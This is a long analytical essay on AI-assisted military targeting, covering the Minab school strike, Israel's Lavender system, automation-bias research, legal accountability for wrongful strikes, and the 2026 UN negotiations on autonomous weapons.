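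The military opened an inquiry, and in March officials told reporters that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel's NPR report, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, and an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) called the role of AI unresolved. The headline refers to the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general, that a human made the final decision.

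In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces hit the school and that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime, according to a Reuters story in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission said that the United States had failed to update its databases or confirm that the building was a military target, and had been "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, wrote that the mission found the US had intentionally targeted the school. That is correct only in the sense that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, since the mission found that the attackers' state of mind was reckless.

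The only accounts of what Maven contributed come from unnamed officials, and they disagree. Those who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and suspected ordinary human error. They said Claude, which worked with Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources and added that an internet search could have prevented the strike.

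Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the internal inquiry, gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account, though its headline overstates it. An analyst had noticed the changes at the school in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Maven did in minutes what used to take staff hours, and some of them expected it to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

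CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did display warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. This need not contradict Bloomberg's account, because staff may have been using more than one program. If CNN's sources are right, though, better software alone would not have prevented the strike on the school.

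The best-supported cause is an out-of-date database entry, which nearly all of these accounts agree on. The missiles at Minab hit the building on the list, but the list was wrong about what the building was. Better image recognition would not have corrected that, although Maven was less accurate than human analysts, identifying objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time compared with their 84 per cent in 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. AI probably made this old kind of mistake more dangerous by speeding up the work and giving some staff the impression that a machine had already checked.

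### Applying Article 57 to a machine's list

The duty to take precautions comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, but both accept that they must take feasible precautions. The ICRC also regards the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds every state.

The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This plainly includes the commander who approves a strike. It should also include whoever sets the threshold on a system like Lavender, because that person decides how doubtful a case can be and still reach the commander. Software cannot owe a legal duty, so no responsibility passes to it.

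Dividing the review of a target among several people can weaken it. In the Israeli procedure, the analyst may expect the intelligence officer to catch a mistake, while that officer and the commander each assume that the analyst has already checked for one. A commander may rely on his staff, since he can't repeat all their work, but he needs some reason to believe that they did it.

These people must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. For a man on Lavender's list, they would need to know that he belongs to Hamas's armed wing or is taking a direct part in the fighting, and that he is the man in the house. The officers said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. For a building, they would need to know what it is used for now. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an attacker in doubt about a school must presume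 it is civilian.

What counts as "feasible" depends heavily on time. A crew about to launch a rocket may leave an officer only seconds, and the law might then require no more than a quick look at the list. A strike on a junior militant asleep at home is rarely that urgent. The base at Minab had been in American databases for years, and looking at a recent photograph would have taken minutes.

Armies reply that they cannot investigate tens of thousands of fighters one by one while those fighters are attacking them. A shortage of analysts does affect what was feasible at the time, but commanders and ministers are partly responsible for that shortage. Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, leaving Central Command with one of its ten, and that nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. A government that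 cuts these staff and then orders a thousand strikes in a day has a weak claim that checking was impossible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence itself showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

If the target is lawful, the planners must still choose weapons to limit harm to civilians and judge whether the strike is proportionate. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant would replace that judgment with a number chosen in advance. An army can reasonably require a general's approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians, but it cannot assume that every strike below that number is proportionate.

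The duty to call off an unlawful strike requires someone to check the target again shortly before the attack. Abraham's sources said that officers sometimes bombed a house after the targeted man had left, because they had not checked in real time that he was still there.

### When approval becomes a formality

No rule states how many seconds an officer must spend checking a target. A more useful test is whether the check could have caught the mistakes the system was known to make. Confirming that the target is a man fails this test almost completely, even if the officer spends ten minutes on it, because a militant's brother is also a man.

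The rejection rate also helps show how well officers check the names. If one name in ten is wrong, competent checkers should reject about one in ten, and checkers who reject only one in a hundred are missing at least nine out of ten mistakes. An army could also insert the files of known civilians into the list, as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans, and count how many the officers approve. It could do this without revealing anything to the enemy, and a commander could use the results to judge whether he can rely on the officers' approvals.

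The officer also needs the power to refuse a target. The sources said their superiors told them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order and shouted at them for more targets. An officer under that pressure may approve a target despite doubting it.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even an officer with time, evidence and authority may give in to automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Participants also responded to how competent the adviser was said to be, as an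 officer might when told that a system is "90 per cent accurate".

Those participants were ordinary members of the public, and nobody's life was at stake. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a situation closer to a real strike. More than 500 participants saw aerial pictures, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Although the researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong, participants reversed their decision in most cases when it disagreed, and their results became much worse.

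Expertise does not reliably protect people from bad AI advice either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 14 percentage points lower than those who received correct advice.

Researchers have tested several safeguards, with mixed results:

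- **A second person.** In flight simulations that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, two-person crews followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone. This is awkward for the Israeli procedure and for the EU's two-person check on face matches, although both call for separate checks and the crews worked together.
- **Training about automation bias.** In the same experiment it reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but they still missed problems that the machine had failed to report. Staff at Minab who waited for a warning would have made this second kind of mistake.
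- **Accountability.** In another study by Skitka's group, people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. An officer whose commander counts targets is answering for something else.
- **Making people think first.** Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people choose food substitutions with AI advice. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed bad advice less often than people who simply received an explanation with it, but they still followed some, and they disliked these designs most.

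Holbrook's participants had also made their own decisions before hearing the robot's opinion, and most of them still deferred to it. Deciding first probably helps most when the officer has solid evidence of his own to recheck. The pictures in that experiment disappeared quickly, so the participants had only their memory to weigh against the robot's opinion.

These experiments give reason to doubt that a signature proves anyone exercised judgment, but none involved trained targeting officers at war, so they cannot show how often such officers make the same mistakes. Since Minab, Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, and Palantir has added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. The Decoder describes a proposal for software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps, which might well have found the school. These checks could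 catch many outdated entries, but they could also make officers more confident that a person or program has already checked the target.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike

| | What an accuser must usually show | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces carried out an unlawful attack | Few courts can hear the case |
| The commander | He ordered a crime, or knew or should have known of one and failed to prevent or punish it | There may be no crime by a subordinate |
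| The approving officer | He meant to attack civilians or, on a wider view, was reckless about it | He may have honestly believed the list |

The state is the least able to avoid responsibility by blaming a machine, because Article 91 of the Protocol, which reflects an older rule, makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do. It must also pay compensation if the case demands it. A victim does not have to identify the officer who made the mistake. But international courts generally need the state's consent to hear a claim, and national courts often refuse to hear claims about combat.

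An individual's criminal liability depends heavily on what they knew. An officer who approves a strike on a school believing it to be a barracks has not deliberately attacked civilians. International tribunals have sometimes treated recklessness as enough for liability, but the treaty of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The UN mission's use of the word "recklessly" about Minab is therefore important, but the mission is not a court, and it was describing the conduct of the United States rather than of any individual.

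People who see an "accountability gap" argue that AI lets each person in the chain blame someone else. In their account, the approving officer trusted the software and the commander trusted the officer. The company that supplied the software disclaims responsibility for the data, and the analyst who entered the building in a database retired years ago. They conclude that nobody is punished, since the software cannot be.

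Defenders of the existing rules answer that people made every important choice. If the reports are true, someone decided to use Lavender, accepted a 10 per cent error rate and let officers approve targets without checking the evidence. Command responsibility exists so that superiors cannot escape blame by staying away from the killing. A general who knows that the approvals are a formality and lets them continue could hardly claim he had no warning.

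This reply is strong where commanders knew of the defect, as they allegedly did in Gaza. It is weaker in a case like Minab, where several people may each have been careless without knowing enough to be reckless. Command responsibility normally depends on a subordinate's crime, and if every subordinate made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

The problem is older than AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because CIA officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office, and the databases meant to catch such errors listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility. It also thought it inappropriate to blame senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. The United States paid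 China compensation, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six.

So the gap is real but fairly narrow. It covers serious carelessness spread among many people, and AI widens it by adding people to the chain and leaving each with less to do. National law can cover part of it. American military law, for example, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence, which a prosecutor can charge without having to prove a war crime. The prosecutor must still prove what each person saw and did, so the army has to keep the version of the list, the age of the data, the warnings on the screen and the time spent on each approval. An army could also make one named officer answerable for the reliability of the whole list, so that he could not defend himself by saying he had only approved one entry.

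### Why these systems escape the rules on autonomous weapons

Lavender and Maven fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon if a person approves each strike. The UN text of September 2026 uses a similar definition, so it doesn't cover them either. Under the Pentagon's directive, a missile aimed at a building that an officer has approved as a target does not require the senior reviews, regardless of how the officer learned of the building.

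Weapons reviews can still apply in countries that review targeting software, such as Britain. Reviewers can measure how often the software is wrong, but it is harder for them to predict how a tired officer will treat a name after checking many others.

It makes sense to keep the categories apart, because a person who examines a proposal properly can stop a mistake that an autonomous weapon would carry out. A ban broad enough to cover every targeting database would also cover software that helps armies avoid hitting schools. But AI does not automatically protect civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in American strikes in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

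But a system avoids the stricter rules for autonomous weapons if a person approves each target, even if he checks too poorly to make the system less dangerous. If officers approve nearly every name in 20 seconds, the system works much like an autonomous weapon with a short delay. States could regulate the approval itself by requiring officers to see the underlying evidence and its date, give reasons for accepting a target as well as for rejecting one, and stay within a limit on approvals per shift.

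## The United Nations text of September 2026 and the Geneva conference of November 2026

On 4 September 2026, government experts meeting in Geneva agreed on a non-binding "set of elements" for a possible international instrument on autonomous weapons. Eleven weeks later, a larger conference in Geneva had to decide whether to start turning the text into a treaty. Most governments there wanted to, but Russia and the United States did not. The conference gave the experts two more years to write a document, which may never become law.

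Both meetings took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most of its rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add another protocol. The parties decide by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

In 2023 the parties asked the experts to agree on what an instrument might contain, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he kept revising, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). He told a later session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the group had held 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

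### The definition in paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 covers combinations of weapons and technology that can together identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by an operator. Aurel Sari, who quotes the paragraph in EJIL: Talk!, expects the questions it leaves open to come up again in any future negotiation.

The definition depends on what a system is "capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read his understanding of the paragraph into the record a few hours before the group adopted its report. He said that neither what a system was designed to do nor its main function matters. Some delegations had proposed definitions based on these criteria, but the group had not accepted them.

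Under a capability test, the imaginary machine gun with a menu setting for automatic fire counts as an autonomous weapon because it has that setting. If the test were purpose, an army could say it had bought the gun for a guard to aim by hand and kept the automatic mode in reserve. A ship's missile-defence gun probably counts under the capability test too, since it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft. This broad definition is harder to evade, but it also gives governments a reason to resist strict rules for the whole category, because many navies already own a weapon in it.

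The words "loss of life" come from the dispute over whether to call these weapons "lethal". In September 2025 the chair tried keeping "lethal" while adding that a weapon was not excluded just because someone used it to damage an object or injure a person, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. He also reads the adopted paragraph to mean that the capability to kill is enough. A robot armed only with a Taser would be harder to classify, since Tasers sometimes kill.

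The group also had to settle whether a weapon "identifies" a target that an engineer has described to it in advance. The chair answered that it does. A weapon remains within the definition if people give it a category of targets and it selects which of them to attack. It falls outside only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves picked a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. A United Nations transcript of the August debate shows that Nigeria was among the delegations that supported adding the word "specific".

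Under the Pentagon's directive, a developer might avoid senior review by calling every tank in a valley a "target group". On the chair's reading, that label would not keep a weapon outside the UN text's definition. The definition would cover a swarm sent to find any tank in the valley, but not a swarm sent against one column of tanks that an officer has marked.

A list of names produced by a program like Lavender would be harder to classify. Suppose an officer approves 500 names, spending 20 seconds on each, and drones then search for those people by their faces. The army could call the list a specific group, but the chair said that the personnel must have determined the group themselves. An officer who checked only that each person was a man has arguably not done that. A court is unlikely to settle the question, because the chair's statement only helps to interpret a non-binding paragraph.

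### What the elements prohibit

The prohibitions begin at paragraph 31. The later text largely follows the order of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, which had four of them:

- using autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering by their nature, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) for any other reason
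- using them if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires in the circumstances
- directing them at civilians or civilian objects
- making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures

The second became paragraph 32, which the ICRC considered essential in its August paper on the July draft. It comes closest to a rule made for autonomous weapons, because it concerns whether the user can foresee what the weapon will do.

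It clearly rules out sending the imaginary loitering munition over the country road, where about half its strikes would hit civilian vehicles, but it does not help a lawyer decide about the road near the front, because it only refers the lawyer back to existing IHL.

### What negotiators removed

The text changed considerably between December and September, mostly by becoming weaker.

| | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Change by 4 September 2026 |
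|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | The limit had disappeared by July |
| Predictability | Users can adequately anticipate and control the effects | The July draft also required predictable and reliable operation, but negotiators deleted those words on the last day |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted on the last day |
| Human assessment | A person assesses the legal obligations, especially the effects of how the weapon selects and engages targets | A requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI was deleted on the last day |
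| Legal review | States "should" review the weapons | Reworded as "must" |

The account of the last day comes from The Washington Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Tan's summary for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the cameras were off and civil society observers were out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The editing lasted around 15 hours, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026).

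Austria publicly confirmed the outline the following week, when it told the United Nations preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes the most striking deletion as a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The December draft required a person to assess the legal obligations, which a commander could do before activating the weapon by considering what it might attack. It did not require a person to approve each target before a strike, a rule that would have banned autonomous weapons altogether. The deletion still matters because the legal assessment is the point at which human judgement enters when nobody approves the individual strike.

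The wording on legal reviews, by contrast, became stronger. In December the draft recommended them "in addition to" states' legal obligations. By the last afternoon, Turkey was listing paragraph 37, on reviews, among the paragraphs that used "must". States that have joined Additional Protocol I already have this duty, so the stronger verb would matter mainly to states that have not.

On the morning of the last day, diplomats were unsure whether there would be a text, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Governments that disliked the cuts had a reason to accept them, because without an agreed report they would have had little to negotiate from in November. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly judged that the report did not reflect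 all the progress the group had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### Who decides, when and with what information

Paragraph 36 covers the human role. When the chair presented the adopted report, he or she spoke of "control and human judgement", as Turkey had. Neither used the term "context-appropriate" from the 2025 drafts.

The December draft listed practical measures under this heading. States should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapons should not be able to change their mission significantly without a person's intervention, including by learning during use. Someone should be able to switch them off in time, or they should disable or destroy themselves.

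These measures closely resemble the lawyer's conditions for the loitering munition. But the draft contained no figures and used the word "should", so a state could set the limit at two days and say it had complied.

The United States proposed a different formula, "good faith human judgement and care". There is a legal argument for it, because IHL judges a commander by what he reasonably decided on the information he had, and contains no separate duty of "control". Soldiers also cannot control an artillery shell after firing it. But good faith describes the commander's state of mind, not his ability to limit the weapon. The soldiers in Gibraltar acted in good faith on false information. "Care" might cover careful planning, but it would not clearly require a way to stop the weapon.

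Paragraphs 38 and 39 cover testing and other precautions during a weapon's life. The July draft called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for weapons whose operation people could trace and explain afterwards. The December draft also called for states to train operators, give them understandable screens, and reduce both bias in the data and users' automation bias. An officer who complied with all this would know much more about his weapon than the people approving Lavender's targets reportedly knew about that program. But the text does not cover programs like Lavender, and SIPRI (2025) had warned that states might be missing an opportunity to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI.

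Paragraphs 41 and 42 deal with responsibility. In the December version, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must prevent and punish violations, and must have effective internal ways to investigate incidents. The armed forces that used the weapon would therefore also investigate the incident. The draft provides for no inspector, no complaints body and no right for victims to see the results.

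Turkey interpreted the text more narrowly than most. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it said that every "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

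Turkey is right that a non-binding text cannot create a duty by itself. But lawyers sometimes use agreed texts as evidence of what states believe the law already requires, which explains why Turkey wanted its reading on the record. If enough states take the same position, a court or later negotiator will find it harder to use the elements as such evidence.

### The two rules the ICRC wanted to add

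The ICRC called the July draft a strong basis for negotiations but asked for two more rules. Neither is in the adopted text.

One proposal would ban autonomous weapons that people set off by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents a person. The wording follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. It would prohibit the hypothetical gun that fires at body heat, whether the gun is in a trench or on a fence. An autonomous attack on a tank would fall outside the ban, even though the crew would probably die, because the weapon's target profile would represent the tank.

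The ICRC treats the infantryman and the tank crew differently, although both are equally lawful targets, because a sensor may not notice when a soldier surrenders or is wounded. A tank crew can also surrender, so the rule reduces this risk without removing it.

The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", which include warships and military radars but not a bus carrying soldiers. The December draft had a weaker version that limited the weapons to "military objects". Read literally, even that would have ruled out attacks on soldiers, since a soldier is not an object. The weaker version was only a recommendation, so removing it took away no existing legal protection, but it was the draft's clearest sentence about what these weapons may attack.

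The ban on targeting people also matters for the police, although a CCW protocol would normally apply only in armed conflict. The ICRC is concerned that once armies have anti-personnel autonomous weapons, they will spread to law enforcement. A border agency could borrow them from the army or buy them from the same manufacturer. If the treaty banned developing such weapons as well as using them, fewer would be available, and weapons that recognise only tanks and radars would be of little use to the police.

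A rule limited to battlefield use would not have this effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it, and many police forces carry expanding bullets that the law of war bans for armies. Governments could likewise ban autonomous weapons in war but allow police to use them, so a treaty meant to protect people from police use would have to cover it explicitly.

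### Whether existing law is enough

At the United Nations preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that international humanitarian law applies fully to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but thought each state should choose its own methods. The Guardian reported that the United States also largely favours leaving controls to individual states, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

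The argument against banning a type of weapon is that an unlawful strike is unlawful whatever weapon carries it out, so a ban would newly prohibit only strikes that would otherwise be lawful. Some of those strikes might have harmed fewer civilians than the alternative, such as an unguided shell or a frightened soldier. Deptula makes this case in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that well-designed autonomous weapons in the hands of trained operators can improve compliance with the law and that a ban would be counterproductive. A country that obeyed a ban might also face an enemy that did not.

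JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most governments reply that the drafters of the existing rules did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria added that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches". For example, one careful state might approve a loitering munition that another careful state refuses. A rule that let autonomous weapons target tanks but not people would be easier for a tired officer to follow and for an investigator to check.

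The ban on mines is a precedent. The law already forbade armies to use mines indiscriminately, but armies kept laying them where civilians walked, and most states eventually decided that only a ban would work. The comparison is imperfect because a mine can kill decades after a war, while a drone's flight may end in two hours. The precedent therefore supports banning a gun left switched on along a border more strongly than banning a munition with a 15-minute timer.

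The deletions of 4 September also weaken the claim that existing law is clear enough. If IHL already requires a weapon to be predictable and reliable, writing that down should not have been difficult. American and Russian lawyers may have feared that an imprecise restatement would come to be treated as a new duty. That concern is legitimate, but it means governments do not agree on what existing law requires.

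A treaty that only repeated the general duties would add little. There is a stronger case for a treaty that sets a few specific limits, above all on targeting people. The September text lacks these limits.

### The Geneva conference

Support for negotiations had grown since September 2025, when Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for them. By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France and Germany, asked the conference for a strict mandate under which the experts would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Britain did not back the proposal.

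By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The count of 70 two months earlier used a stricter test, so the difference between the two figures does not show how many governments changed their positions.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute about the rights of observers, and that Russia held up the agenda. The talks ran past their Friday deadline. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal by Friday evening.

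The most detailed account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), describes how the proposed task changed over the last few days. Løvold, who is openly critical of the result, wrote it for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates new international law.

| When | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
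| Thursday evening | The main terms are in square brackets, meaning that delegations dispute them; "consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly specifying and codifying existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2.00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
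| By 3.30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A dozen states had wanted to finish within one year. By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had given up the promise that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the wording "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said informally that Moscow had not authorized the head of the Russian delegation to agree to any negotiations.

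The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A government that dislikes the draft can therefore weaken it first and then refuse to make it law.

### Collapse or progress

The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

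These accounts agree on what the conference decided but compare it with different things. The attempt to begin negotiating a binding treaty failed, though the talks continue. Most governments wanted such a treaty, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped to see it concluded in 2026. The group's new task is a small advance on its previous one, because the experts must now draft an instrument and not just the elements of one.

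The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one five years later. But that resolution, which Russia itself sponsored, specified a convention. The November decision leaves the legal form open, which weakens it more than the word "elaborate" does.

The optimistic reading also depends on Russia and the United States changing their position by 2028. They could do so if, for example, cheap autonomous weapons spread to armed groups that threaten them, but neither government did anything in Geneva to suggest that it expects to change. The Guardian reported that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. The parties added a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war and does not limit which weapons armies may use.

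JURIST reported that the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Austria had already told the preparatory meeting that more deliberation would not settle what the experts had failed to settle in their last week. Judging by that week, Austria was probably right, because the disagreement was about whether there should be new limits at all, and two more years of drafting will not by themselves resolve it.

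### Treaties made outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate one elsewhere, such as in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution and no state has a veto. In autumn 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 votes in favour. The full Assembly had adopted earlier resolutions with 152 votes in 2023 and 166 in 2024, and the 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025.

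These votes show wide concern but overstate support for a treaty, because voting for a resolution does not oblige a government to negotiate or join one. The Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states is a better measure, though it includes some that were only open to the idea.

The Arms Trade Treaty is the nearest precedent for using the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons cannot do the same yet, because they have no finished treaty to bring to a vote. They would first need the Assembly to set up a negotiation, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

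Governments can also leave the UN's forums. After the CCW produced only modest rules on mines in 1996, a group of states negotiated the 1997 ban among themselves. Others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a weaker CCW protocol on cluster munitions, which would have bound some major producers that had rejected the ban. The protocol failed after many supporters of the ban opposed it because they thought it would legitimise the weapons.

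The drawback of all these routes is that the states with the most weapons may stay out. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the mine ban, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear weapons ban. At the September meeting, Russia said that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums was counterproductive, and Britain described the CCW as "uniquely suited" to the work.

A treaty can still influence states outside it. The United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades without joining the treaty that bans them, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But treaties can also lose members. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack. Governments in their position would probably be slow to give up autonomous weapons.

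Social pressure may also work less well for these weapons than it did for mines. Anyone who finds a mine can photograph it and show that an army has broken the rule. A drone that chose its own target may look identical to one that a soldier steered, and the proof would be in software logs that only the army holds. A treaty made outside the CCW would therefore need to require states to keep those logs and let outsiders examine them after a disputed strike. Negotiators could agree on such a requirement more easily without Russia and the United States, but it would not apply to Russian or American drones.
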